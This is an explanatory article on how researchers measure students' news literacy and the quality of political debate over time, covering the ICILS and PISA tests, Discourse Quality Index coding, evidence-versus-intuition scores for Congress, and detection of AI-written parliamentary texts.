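The Stanford group's two surveys cannot support the News Literacy Project's statement, in its 2019 *Study*, that the group had found little change in students' ability since 2016. *Evaluating Information* (Wineburg, McGrew and colleagues, 2016) reported on the development of the tasks. The group tried out 56 tasks in 12 states, at sites that included schools in Los Angeles and the Minneapolis suburbs, and collected 7,804 responses. The later survey used six tasks and a national sample, so neither the questions nor the students were comparable.

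Repeating the same tasks would not solve the problem, because the web changes. The tests in the school-district study used a tweet about the Syrian war, a photo of flowers supposedly damaged by the Fukushima nuclear disaster and an article by the head of eBay. Such material can disappear, and younger students may not know what it refers to. A task can also become easier if someone adds information about an organisation's funding to its Wikipedia article, or if a well-known study exposes the site used in the task. Students in 2027 could then outscore students in 2019 without being better at evaluating sources.

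Researchers can replace an old website with a new one of the same kind, but the new one may be harder or easier. When Wineburg and colleagues piloted their lessons with 441 students, they wrote two versions of the test with identical questions about different online content, and gave one version before the lessons and the other afterwards. Scores rose whichever version came first, but the size of the gain depended on the order. To measure a trend, researchers would therefore have to link the old and new tasks.

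AI summaries, which many search engines now offer (Fraillon, 2025, *ICILS 2028*), make the comparison even harder. A student checking the climate website once had to search for the organisation, choose a trustworthy result, find the passage about funding and work out why the funding mattered. Now she may only have to type the name and read in a summary that fossil fuel companies fund the site and climate scientists reject its claims. The task still tests whether she thinks to leave the site, but she may be able to skip most of the other steps. If the summary repeats the organisation's description of itself, it may mislead her.

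A score from 2019 is closer to an unaided score than one from 2026, even if the instructions are identical. Two students in the same classroom might also see different AI summaries. Test designers could record what appears on each screen if they want to measure people with AI help, or switch the summaries off if they want to measure them without it.

### Falling scores in ICILS

The International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS) has eighth-grade pupils work in applications built for the test rather than on the web, which keeps changing. The IEA, which also runs the international civics test, ran it in 2013, 2018 and 2023. *An International Perspective on Digital Literacy* (Fraillon, 2024) reports results for 132,998 pupils at 5,299 schools in the 2023 round. Each pupil completed two of seven half-hour modules. Each module has short tasks that lead up to a larger one, such as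 making a presentation.

The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *International Computer and Information Literacy Study* reports that only 49 per cent of pupils reached Level 2, at which they can use a computer independently to gather and manage information. Those below it could not make basic judgments about whether digital information was credible, relevant or useful. One per cent reached Level 4, which requires evaluative judgment when searching for information. The European Union wants fewer than 15 per cent of pupils to be below Level 2 by 2030, but in 2023 the average was 43 per cent across the 22 member states in the study.

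Scores in countries with comparable results were typically lower in 2023 than in 2013 or 2018. No country that took part in both 2013 and 2023 improved (IEA, 2024). Germany's average fell from 523 in 2013 to 518 in 2018 and 502 in 2023, a total of about 0.2 standard deviations.

Chatbots can explain little of the decline in scores, because pupils in the Northern Hemisphere took the 2023 test within about seven months of ChatGPT's release, and Germany's scores had started to fall before 2018. The pandemic may have contributed to the later decline.

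The fall is harder to interpret because ICILS combines understanding computers, gathering information, producing it and communicating digitally into one score. Pupils who have grown up with phones may be worse at editing a slide on a desktop computer but no worse at spotting an unreliable source. The trend also depends on the modules IEA kept secret and reused. Four of the seven modules in 2023 came from 2018, and only two of those went back to 2013. If the software in the older modules now looks unfamiliar to pupils, they may score lower even if they judge information as well as before.

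### The tests planned for 2028 and 2029

The next round of ICILS, in 2028, will include AI (IEA, *ICILS 2028*), and the OECD's PISA study will assess media and AI literacy for the first time (The Educator, *World's biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*).

| | ICILS | PISA media and AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Field trial | March to May 2027 | 2028 |
| Main test | February to May 2028 in the Northern Hemisphere, September to November in the Southern | 2029 |
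| International report | 2029 | to follow |
| Earlier rounds | 2013, 2018, 2023 | none |

Fraillon says ICILS will measure how well pupils write and revise prompts and whether they can judge the accuracy of an AI system's output. He expects these tasks to appear in both parts of the test: computer and information literacy, and *computational thinking* (solving problems in ways a computer can carry out). In IEA Insider (2025), however, the European Commission places the tasks in computational thinking and says this part will become compulsory.

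If the AI tasks count towards the information literacy score, pupils could score higher in 2028 because they write good prompts, even if they had become worse at judging websites. Reporting results from the reused modules separately would help to reveal this. IEA also starts developing each test at least four years before the main survey (IEA Insider, 2024), so some of the AI tasks may look dated by the time pupils see them.

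PISA will come closer to the Stanford tasks. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the framework, describes an exercise in which pupils play journalists checking a news story. They search for other sources, decide whether the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, and send their editor the evidence. They will probably use a simulated internet, so every pupil could see the same search results and the OECD could reuse the task unchanged. A simulation can also record what pupils do, which would help researchers distinguish pupils who never looked beyond the story from those who checked it but drew the wrong conclusion.

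In the draft's example, a search returns a list of links, as searches did before AI summaries. Pupils may use simulated AI systems in other tasks, and the accompanying questionnaire may measure how susceptible they are to misinformation. The framework is still open to revision.

ACER, which will run PISA 2029, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. The assessment would be far broader than the Stanford survey, but it would have no score from before chatbots for comparison. A second measurement is not guaranteed either, because media and AI literacy is PISA's "innovative domain" for 2029, an extra subject that has changed from one round to the next.

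## How do researchers score the quality of a debate by hand?

Parliaments have published their debates for generations, so researchers can score arguments that politicians made before chatbots existed. The best-known scheme is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), in which readers score each speech on the speaker's reasons, respect for others and willingness to compromise. It comes closer to measuring deliberative capacity than a civics test does, because speakers have to defend a position in front of people who disagree. But researchers have mostly used it to compare institutions rather than to track change over decades, and the speakers are usually politicians.

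### Habermas's idea of a good discussion

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) bases the index on the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, and that people find out which norms meet this test by arguing about them. In an ideal discussion, anyone may take part and raise any claim. Speakers give reasons for their claims, consider the common good, respect other people and their arguments, and look for agreement. They also mean what they say and give way to a better argument.

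Habermas accepts that real debates rarely come close to this. Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues (2010) report in *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* that he has endorsed the index, writing that it captures "essential features of proper deliberation". The index leaves out sincerity because coders can't observe what a speaker really wants. It measures openness to a better argument only indirectly, through how speakers treat counterarguments and whether they offer a compromise.

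### Seven codes

Coders score each speech separately and treat an interruption as a speech of its own. They score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what decision to take or avoid. Clarifying questions and remarks on other subjects get no score.

| Code | Lowest level | Middle levels | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision interrupts the speech | – | 1: speaker can take part normally |
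| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 1: a reason without a clear link to the demand, or only an illustration; 2: one complete justification | 3: two or more complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: interests of particular groups | 1: neutral | 2a: greatest good of the greatest number; 2b: help for the least advantaged |
| Respect toward groups the policy would help | 0: only negative statements | 1: nothing explicit either way | 2: at least one positive statement |
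| Respect toward others' demands | 0: only negative statements | 1: nothing explicit either way | 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 1: mentions and disparages them; 2: mentions them neutrally | 3: mentions and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position | 1: a compromise that belongs on another agenda | 2: a compromise for the current decision |

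A speech can get 0, 2a and 2b for content at the same time. Coders leave the counterarguments code blank if there are none to answer.

The level of justification depends on the structure of an argument. In the British House of Commons, David Rendel said that taxing men and women separately would give women the courage to leave an abusive household. He named a policy and explained what it would achieve, so he got a 2. Jacqui Lait, another MP, suggested that if parents didn't need receipts, they could spend their childcare allowance on washing machines. She got a 1 because she offered no argument or evidence that they would. The score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so a councillor who opposed a tram because it would lower house prices would get a 2 even if trams usually raise them.

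### Scoring a speech about the tram

Suppose a councillor says this in a debate on the tram loan:

> I am against borrowing 40 million euros. The interest will come out of the home care budget, and pensioners who live alone will lose visits. Councillor Weber says the tram will cut traffic. I take that seriously, but my side of town hardly drives into the centre. Let us build half the line and pay for it from reserves.

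Two careful coders could score it differently:

| Code | Coder A | Coder B | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 1 | 1 | |
| Level of justification | 2 | 3 | Has she also justified building half the line? |
| Content of justification | 0 | 0 and 2b | Are pensioners who live alone among the least advantaged? |
| Respect toward groups | 1 | 1 | |
| Respect toward demands | 1 | 1 | |
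| Respect toward counterarguments | 2 | 3 | Does "I take that seriously" value the argument? |
| Constructive politics | 1 | 2 | Does half a line belong in a debate about the loan? |

The rules don't settle these questions. An unstated link counts if everyone in the debate would clearly understand it, and Coder B thinks they would all see that using reserves avoids interest. The Commons debate has a precedent for each side on counterarguments. An MP who replied "I hear what the hon. Lady says" got a 2, and a minister who said her opponent "raises an important issue" got a 3.

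Steenbergen and colleagues added three codes together: level of justification, respect toward groups, and one point for any appeal to the common good. The total runs from 0 to 6. Coder A gives the councillor 3 and Coder B gives her 5. The standard deviation among speeches in the Commons debate was 1.7, so the coders' 2-point disagreement is larger than the typical difference between a speech and the average.

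### How often coders agree

Coders did much better than this in the original test, a five-hour Commons debate on women's issues in February 1998. Two coders read it separately and picked out the same 56 speeches. They made nine decisions about each speech, three of them about content, and agreed on 461 of the 504, or 91.5 per cent.

That figure slightly overstates the coders' agreement, because three of the nine decisions had the same answer every time. No speaker complained about an interruption, every speech mentioned a group's interests, and nobody offered a compromise. On the other six decisions, the coders agreed 87 per cent of the time.

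Coders also agree sometimes by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the level of justification, actual agreement was 0.732 and chance would have produced about 0.304, so kappa is (0.732 − 0.304) / (1 − 0.304) = 0.615.

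| Decision | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 73.2% | 0.615 |
| First appeal to the common good | 87.5% | 0.775 |
| Second appeal to the common good | 96.4% | 0.837 |
| Respect toward groups | 87.5% | 0.746 |
| Respect toward demands | 89.3% | 0.844 |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 89.3% | 0.559 |

The counterargument code has the lowest kappa, although it comes closest to measuring whether speakers weigh opposing reasons. Both coders saw a counterargument to answer in only five speeches, and just one coder saw one in another five.

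The coders, Marco Steenbergen and Jürg Steiner, had helped invent the scheme, so people who learn it from a manual may agree less often. Later tests have generally shown good agreement too, so the codes are usable, though the one that matters most for deliberative capacity needs the most checking.

### Do the codes measure one thing?

Adding codes together makes sense only if they tend to rise and fall together. In the Commons debate, the three codes in the total had an average correlation of 0.79. Respect toward demands tended to be lower in speeches that scored well on the other codes, but that comparison used only nine speeches.

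The results were different in a larger set of 29 debates from Switzerland, the United States and Germany. Elaborate justifications correlated with appeals to the common good (0.61), and respect correlated with compromise (0.39). But justification had almost no correlation with respect (0.08), which suggests that the scheme measures at least two things.

*From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) points out that the scheme has no standard procedure for combining the codes. The way researchers combine them could determine whether a trend rises or falls. Suppose that over 20 years a chamber's average for justification rises from 1.8 to 2.2, while its average for respect toward counterarguments falls from 1.8 to 1.2. The simple total falls from 3.6 to 3.4, but if researchers count justification twice, the total rises from 5.4 to 5.6. Publishing a separate trend for each code would be safer.

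### What institutions do to a debate

In their comparison of legislatures, Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues (2005), in *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures*, found better deliberation under five conditions:

- parties share power, as they do in Switzerland
- the country has a presidential system
- the debate takes place in a second chamber
- the public is not present
- the issue does not divide the parties sharply

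These conditions mainly made exchanges more respectful. Closed sessions had more respect and compromise, while public ones had more elaborate reasons and more appeals to the common good. One likely explanation is that when voters are watching, politicians speak to them and gain little by praising an opponent's argument.

Steiner and colleagues also found that unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions typically followed high-quality debates. Good discussion may have produced the agreement, or the parties may already have been close, which would have made it easier to be polite and to vote together.

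Given the institutional findings, a drop in these scores does not necessarily mean that deliberative capacity has eroded. If a parliament started to broadcast its committee meetings, respect scores could fall within a year even though every member was as capable as before. To detect erosion, researchers would have to compare public sessions with other public sessions, and debates on divisive issues with debates on equally divisive ones.

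### The Swiss parliament and Belgian television

*A Decline in the Quality of Debate?*, by Wyss, Beste and Bächtiger, is the best long record of a single parliament. It covers Swiss debates on immigration from 1968 to 2014 and uses a different measure, cognitive complexity, which reflects how far speakers distinguish between points of view and connect them. Complexity fell over the period, but Wyss and colleagues trace the fall to the rise of the Swiss People's Party (SVP), whose style the other parties hardly took up.

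The debates became less complex, but the change may have come from who was elected. As with the changing mix of pupils in the American civics test, the average could have fallen without any speaker getting worse.

In *Deliberative Discussion or Empty Rhetoric?*, Turkenburg and Goovaerts set out to apply the DQI's justification codes to 35 years of televised election debates in Belgium. In *How Contextual Features Shape Incivility Over Time*, Goovaerts and Turkenburg (2023) studied incivility in 4,102 contributions by politicians to 24 such debates between 1985 and 2019. *Destructive or Deliberative?*, Bächtiger's (2022) review of Goovaerts's doctoral thesis, reports that neither poorly justified arguments nor incivility had become more common. Populists, men and opposition politicians were the least civil.

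The result is good evidence against a general collapse in how politicians argue on television in Belgium, but 24 debates over 34 years could be too few to detect a modest decline. The series also ends three years before ChatGPT's release, so it is more useful as a baseline than as evidence about delegation.

### Stories, jokes and tone of voice

The political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young object that calm, rational argument suits a privileged few, and that discussion should also include personal testimony, storytelling and rhetoric. Such speech scores low on the original DQI. A mother who asks the council for a tram and describes how long her disabled son waits for a bus each morning might get a 1 for justification, because she has only illustrated her demand, while a councillor could get a 2 with one dry sentence about travel times. The scheme also has no code for humour,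 and a transcript doesn't record tone of voice.

Newer versions add a code for personal stories. Marlène Gerber and colleagues used one at Europolis, where citizens from across the European Union discussed policy. They found that people who gave sophisticated justifications also tended to tell stories, so the two styles may compete less than the critics fear. The codes correlated with one another at Europolis, unlike in the 29 parliamentary debates.

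The objection still matters for trends. If politicians now tell more stories than they did in 1970, justification scores under the original codes would fall even if speakers had thought just as hard about the issue. Researchers could check for this failure of measurement invariance by testing whether scores fell only in speeches that contain a story.

### Politeness without thought

A speaker can praise an opponent's argument and then ignore it. Steenbergen and colleagues chose not to score general politeness, because parliamentary manners often have little to do with real respect. But a well-placed compliment still raises a speaker's score under their codes, as the councillor's "I take that seriously" shows.

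One possible remedy is a scale on which each step depends on the one before. A speaker who gives no decent reason stays at the bottom, however courteous she is. To climb, she must first give a reason, then refer to what others have said, then give a sophisticated justification, and finally show explicit respect for the others' arguments. Of 180 people at Europolis, 22 per cent were at the bottom of this scale and 28 per cent at the top.

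That stops politeness from making up for missing reasons, but it doesn't show whether a speaker is sincere. Michael Neblo and colleagues asked coders with differing political views to judge sincerity and the soundness of arguments, and agreement was around 80 per cent. Coders who agree can still be wrong, because a practised speaker may fool all of them.

A speech also gets the same score whoever wrote it. If an aide or an AI system drafts the councillor's text, she can reach the top level of justification without working out either reason herself. Her unprepared replies to interruptions would be better evidence of what she can do unaided. The DQI already treats interruptions as separate speeches, so researchers could compare prepared speeches with quick exchanges in the same debate.

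### Revisions and the Listening Quality Index

Researchers have changed the scheme repeatedly. The Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Bachtiger* page describes a 2009 version that divides sophisticated justification into two kinds, one that gives several complete reasons and one that examines a single problem in depth. The 2009 version also measures equality by how often and how long each person speaks. Other versions record whether speakers refer to one another's arguments.

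Researchers still have no agreed standard for good deliberation. Bächtiger and Lindell quote John Dryzek's complaint that the index doesn't show whether a debate is good enough, and propose comparing debates with a best-practice case. A study of erosion doesn't need a threshold, because it only measures whether scores have changed.

Researchers can change how they code debates without losing the trend, because they can apply the new codes to a speech from 1970. A school test doesn't allow this, since nobody can go back and give the 1999 pupils new questions. If researchers mix old and new speeches and remove the dates, the same coders can score both without knowing which is which. Old speeches may still lose marks unfairly, because modern coders could miss an unstated link that everyone in the chamber understood at the time.

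The DQI gives no score at all to someone who listens carefully and stays silent. Mary Scudder's Listening Quality Index fills that gap by scoring every pair of listener and speaker, so a discussion among four people who all speak produces 12 scores. It has seven levels:

- **0:** the listener admits she wasn't listening.
- **1:** she says she listened, but interrupted so much that she silenced the speaker.
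- **2:** she let the speaker talk but can't recall what he said.
- **3:** she can recall it.
- **4:** she also responded in some way, such as by nodding.
- **5:** she responded to the substance.
- **6:** the speaker felt that she had heard him.

As on the scale used at Europolis, a listener can't skip a level. Someone who silences the speaker stays at level 1 even if she remembers every word. The index measures a part of deliberative capacity that is mostly absent from transcripts, but researchers have to question participants soon after the discussion, so they can't use it on old debates.

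### The cost of a trend, and whose capacity it shows

Coding by hand is slow, and the way researchers sample speeches greatly affects how many they must code to detect a trend. If speeches were independent, researchers would need about 390 from each of two periods for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 SD. But speeches in the same debate resemble one another. If a fifth of the variation lies between debates, researchers who score 50 speeches per debate need about 4,200 speeches per period, from about 85 debates. Scoring only five per debate reduces the total to about 700 speeches but requires about 140 debates.

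If coding a speech takes ten minutes, two coders would spend about 1,400 hours per period on the first plan and 235 on the second. The actual time saved would be less, because coders have to read the rest of a debate to know which counterarguments a speaker ignored.

Even a precise trend in parliamentary scores would describe only a few hundred unusual people. Voters and parties select politicians partly for their skill in speaking, and politicians often defend a position their party has chosen. Their style also depends on the audience. In an experiment with Flemish citizens that Bächtiger describes, incivility reduced trust in general, but politically cynical people didn't mind it and trusted a politician slightly more after a poorly justified statement. A politician who wants cynical people's votes might therefore leave out her best arguments on purpose. Scores in parliament could fall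 while citizens' own judgment stayed the same, or hold steady while it declined.

Researchers also score ordinary people. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, adapted the DQI to online chats among 1,173 Americans and had a language model do the coding. Citizens lack a long record because families and workplaces, unlike parliaments, did not keep transcripts of their arguments in 1970.

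## Can software track the quality of public argument over decades?

Software can score millions of speeches, enough to follow a parliament for more than a century, whereas hand coding limits researchers to a few thousand. The longest series of such scores covers the US Congress, where language has shifted from evidence towards intuition since the mid-1970s. The scores reflect how speakers express themselves, which can change while their ability to reason stays the same. Since late 2022, the scores may also reflect the style of the AI systems that draft some of the speakers' texts.

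### Three ways to score a sentence

A sentence from the tram debate can illustrate all three methods: "Passenger counts show that our buses run half empty, so I oppose the tram loan."

In the simplest method, researchers list words that signal evidence and words that signal intuition, then count the matches for each list. On the lists used for Congress, "show" is an evidence word and nothing in the sentence is an intuition word, so the sentence scores 1 for evidence and 0 for intuition. This method misses "counts", which means much the same here as "data". *Embeddings* reduce this problem. Software processes the whole archive and gives each word a long row of numbers, so that words used in similar surroundings get similar numbers. "Counts" would probably end up near "statistics" and "data", which are on the evidence list. The software then averages the numbers for the sentence's main words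 and measures how close the result is to the average for each list.

A *classifier* learns from examples that people have already coded. In a simple version, each word has a weight, and a text counts as justified if its starting score plus the weights of its words is above zero. If the starting score is −1.2 and the weights are 0.6 for "show", 0.9 for "so" and 0.2 for "oppose", the councillor's sentence scores 0.5 and counts as justified. During training, the software adjusts the weights until its results match the human codes as often as possible. Researchers then test it on coded texts that they kept out of training, because a classifier can do well on its training texts by memorising their quirks.

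DelibAnalysis, by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs and Giovanna Di Marzo Serugendo, trains a classifier on a simplified version of the DQI and applies it to online political comments. A later tool, AQuA, combines 20 measures, such as justification and respect, into a score from 0 to 4. Its developers validated it against human coding of the Europolis discussions, as Flechtner (2026) notes in *The Deliberative Deficit*. Even if a tool agrees well with human coders on citizens' discussions at one event, it may not do so on parliamentary speeches from 1970, so researchers would have to code a new sample of those speeches to check.

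A language model can apply a codebook directly. Researchers give it a passage and the definition of a code, and ask for a score. One model might give the councillor's sentence a 2 for justification, because half-empty buses are a reason to doubt that a tram would fill. Another might give it a 1, because she never explains why a tram would attract no more passengers than a bus.

*From DQI to C-DQI* found that such disagreements were common when six models scored 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. The researchers cut the transcripts into passages of up to 1,500 words and averaged the scores for each meeting. They measured agreement between models with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With codes adapted from the DQI, alpha averaged 0.40, and it was only 0.08 for the level of justification. When a model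 wrote its own codebook after reading ten transcripts, alpha rose to 0.57 or 0.58. Those codebooks replaced justification with features such as procedural decorum, which had the highest agreement (0.83). Software may therefore be most consistent when scoring the features of a debate that reveal least about reasoning.

The human check in that study was indirect. Experts judged 162 short exchanges as good or bad deliberation, and the researchers discarded those on which two experts disagreed. A seventh model matched the experts on 82 per cent of 50 exchanges held out for testing. With so few exchanges, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 90 per cent, and it would probably be lower with the disputed cases included. The researchers then used the seventh model to classify all 36,341 exchanges in the 100 meetings. Its classifications correlated at 0.59 with the DQI-based scores, which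 gives some support to the overall ranking of meetings but very little to any single code.

### Evidence and intuition in Congress

Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, started with 14.2 million speeches on the floor of Congress between 1879 and 2022. They removed procedural remarks, duplicates, very short speeches and garbled text, leaving 8.4 million speeches by Democrats and Republicans. Every two-year session has at least 35,000.

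To build the word lists, the researchers chose a few seed words, used software to find related ones, and had people recruited online rate how well each word fitted. They kept 49 evidence words, such as "proof" and "statistics", and 35 intuition words, such as "gut" and "opinion". They split long speeches into passages of about 150 words and measured how close each passage was to the two lists. Because length affects closeness, they subtracted the average for passages of similar length, then expressed the results in standard deviations. The final score is

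evidence-minus-intuition (EMI) = standardised closeness to evidence list − standardised closeness to intuition list

A passage that is 1.0 SD closer than usual to the evidence list and 0.4 SD closer than usual to the intuition list scores 0.6. A positive score means the passage leans more towards evidence than the typical passage in the archive. It doesn't mean the evidence is true or relevant.

The average was fairly stable until the 1940s, apart from dips around 1900 and during the Great Depression. It rose to a peak of 0.36 in 1975–76, then fell almost linearly by about 0.03 per session, reaching its lowest level on record in the last session, 2021–22. The total fall of about 0.7 is roughly half the standard deviation among individual passages, assuming that closeness to one list is unrelated to closeness to the other. Both parties declined, although Republicans dropped more steeply in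 the last session. The fall began almost half a century before ChatGPT, so any later effect of AI would have to appear as a departure from an existing trend.

Aroyehun and colleagues checked several other explanations for the trend. Congress might have shifted to subjects that people discuss in less factual terms, but the trend looked much the same when every topic had equal weight. The words on the lists might also have changed meaning, so the researchers trained separate embeddings for each 20-year slice of the archive. Meanings were fairly stable, and the trend remained.

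The researchers also compared the scores with human judgment. Online participants rated 592 passages, about 40 from each decade. When a passage they considered evidence-based was paired with one they considered intuitive, the evidence-based passage had the higher EMI score 79 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This figure was at least 90 per cent in each of the five decades from 1959 to 2008, but only 60 per cent in the decade starting in 1889 and 74 per cent for passages since 2019.

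This check supports using the score to sort passages from the same period. It is weaker evidence for the trend over time, because the researchers drew equal numbers of passages from the high and low ends of each decade's scores. A better test would have readers rate a random sample from each decade, shuffled and undated, to see whether they also find speeches from 2020 less evidence-based than those from 1975.

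The intuition list includes "lie", "dishonest", "propaganda" and "fake news", so a member who accuses an opponent of lying and then cites three official reports would lose some credit for the reports. Part of the decline could reflect a rise in accusations rather than a fall in the use of evidence. The parties' voting records also diverged as EMI fell.

Even a real change in language could have causes other than weaker reasoning. Aroyehun and colleagues point to party leaders' control over who speaks and to live television, which reached the House in 1979 and the Senate in 1986. This fits the finding from hand coding that politicians argue differently in public. *When Congress moves from evidence to intuition*, the researchers' account of their work, describes an earlier study of politicians' online exchanges with members of the public. Citizens answered factual language with factual language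 and appeals to sincerity with similar appeals, even when the same two people talked on separate occasions. Because people can change their style between conversations, a change in style is poor evidence of a lasting change in their ability to reason.

### Do other long series agree?

Cognitive complexity also fell in the Swiss immigration debates, but Wyss and colleagues traced that fall to the rise of one party. In Congress both parties changed, so a shift in seats between them cannot explain the trend. Within each party, however, less factual members may have replaced more factual ones. Comparing long-serving members early and late in their careers would help separate this turnover from change in individual members.

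Readability gives another long series. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Readability formulas rate presidents' State of the Union messages as much easier to read now than in the nineteenth century. But presidents sent the message to Congress in writing from 1801 until 1912, and Woodrow Wilson went back to delivering it as a speech in 1913. Much of the change may therefore be due to the switch from writing to speech. Punctuation also affects the scores. A 30-word sentence with 1.5 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 13.8, while the same words split into two equal sentences have a grade of 8.0.

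The decline in difficulty started long before evidence language peaked in 1975–76, so the two series do not reflect the same event. Together with the Belgian election debates, where argument did not deteriorate between 1985 and 2019, they do not support the idea of a single, general decline in political reasoning.

### What breaks a trend in text

Changes in who speaks, and for how long, can alter an average score without any change in ability. British MPs, for example, now speak more often but for less time (Bhattacharya and Holden Bates 2024, *Why are MPs speaking more often but for less time?*). An MP who gives four complete reasons in one long speech gets the top DQI score of 3 for justification. If she instead gives one in each of four short speeches, each speech gets a 2 and her average falls. Aroyehun and colleagues adjusted for length, which a raw average of DQI scores would not do.

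Online comments are even harder to compare over time, because platforms change their rules. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of automatic moderation in which deleting comments that broke the rules improved users' later behaviour, while hiding them did not have the same effect. If a newspaper began deleting such comments, its readers' civility scores could rise without readers getting any better at weighing an argument, because the worst comments would disappear from the archive and people would write more carefully.

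The scoring software can also change. If a research group scores each year's debates with the newest language model, a stricter model will make that year's speakers look worse. The Israeli study's six models had near-zero agreement on justification, which shows how large this effect could be. Researchers can avoid it by rescoring the whole archive with one model and checking every new model against a fixed set of human-coded speeches from each decade. They can download and keep an open-weight model, but a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.

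A model may score the same text differently on different runs, so Li and colleagues scored each chat message three times and averaged the results. They also compared the scores with those of a second model and, for 108 messages, with human judgment. These precautions mattered because the main scoring model was also the chatbot that some participants had talked to before their group discussion. If those participants picked up its phrasing, it may have scored their messages too high.

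### How much political text does AI write?

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for AI-written passages in British written statements and Swedish motions (proposals by members of parliament) in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*. To train a classifier, they took 1,400 texts per country from before ChatGPT, had a language model summarise them, and had models write new texts from the summaries. The classifier learned which words and word pairs were more typical of the original texts and which of the AI-written ones. It correctly classified 95 per cent of held-out paragraphs in English and 97 per cent in Swedish.

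The researchers then ran the detector on newer texts, first on each whole text and then on its paragraphs. The table gives the share of texts it flagged as AI-written.

| UK year | Whole text | At least one paragraph | Swedish session | Whole text | At least one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
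| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The first row for each country gives the rate of false alarms, because its texts date from before ChatGPT. Sweden's later figures are far above that rate. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* puts the last session's total at around 300 of some 3,000 motions. The British evidence is weaker. At the usual volume, only about 250 statements would have appeared in the first four months of 2026, so the jump to 2.1 per cent may come from about five of them. The paragraph figures also rose in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. That rise could be chance, or ordinary changes in official language could be raising the number of false alarms.

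The true shares could also be higher than those in the table, because people may edit AI text or use models whose style the classifier was not trained to recognize. None of the texts disclosed AI use.

These are written documents, and Suvanto and colleagues avoided speech transcripts because they may contain traces of spontaneous talk. The evidence on spoken debate is mostly anecdotal. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that many colleagues use tools such as ChatGPT every day to draft letters and speeches, and that his team listens for phrases such as "I rise to speak in support of". Counting such phrases cannot show what share of speeches were written with chatbots, because MPs used the phrases before chatbots existed and may also copy them from one another.

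AI may also be increasing the volume of parliamentary text. Written questions in the British parliament doubled between 2024 and 2025, and Commons clerks blamed AI, according to The Spectator's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026). But 2024 was an election year, so members had fewer weeks to ask questions. The Hansard Society, which studies parliament, has suggested the ambition of the many new MPs as another possible explanation.

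The closest estimate for letters from the public comes from complaints to a US financial regulator. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that AI had helped write about 18 per cent of complaint text by late 2024. This shows how quickly people can adopt AI for writing to officials, although complaints about banks are not political argument.

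### Better texts, weaker writers?

AI help can improve a text directly. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI suggestions improved people's writing when they were whole paragraphs, but not when they were single sentences. Writers felt less ownership of the improved texts. Behrendt and colleagues describe another experiment, in which an assistant suggested new wording during one-to-one chats about gun control. The conversations improved, and people felt better understood.

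A quality score includes any improvement that comes from AI help, not just the writer's own skill. The average score for parliamentary motions could therefore hold steady or rise while members' unaided writing got worse. The same problem arises when some people answer a survey with a chatbot's help.

Dropping the flagged motions would not fully solve the problem. If the weakest writers were the first to use AI, removing their texts would leave a stronger group than in 2021 and make unaided writing look better than it is, or worse if the strongest writers switched first. An AI-written motion also does not prove that its sponsor has delegated her judgment, because the text would look the same if she had worked out the argument herself and asked for help only with the wording.

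### Good manners without shared reasoning

Flechtner's study shows that a discussion can get a good process score even when the collective reasoning is far from good. In 1,320 of the study's 1,980 runs, five AI agents discussed a topic from a real citizens' assembly, such as climate policy or health care. The study covered 12 topics and 11 combinations of models. AQuA gave the discussions an average score of 2.94, compared with 2.98 for the human speakers at Europolis.

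Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which measures whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. Each participant rates a set of considerations and ranks several policies, before and after the discussion. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings correlate, and take the gap between the two:

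DRI = 1 − 2 × average gap

If two people's views of the considerations have a correlation of 0.6 and their policy rankings have a correlation of 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and the DRI for that pair is 0.2. People can disagree completely and still score well if their different policy rankings follow from different views of the considerations.

In the human assemblies, discussion raised the Deliberative Reason Index by about 0.10 on average. AI groups with detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained about 0.03, though their scores fell on some contested ethical questions. Their initial views were only about a third as diverse as the human groups'. In the transcripts, the agents politely acknowledged one another and elaborated on a shared position, but rarely defended incompatible positions.

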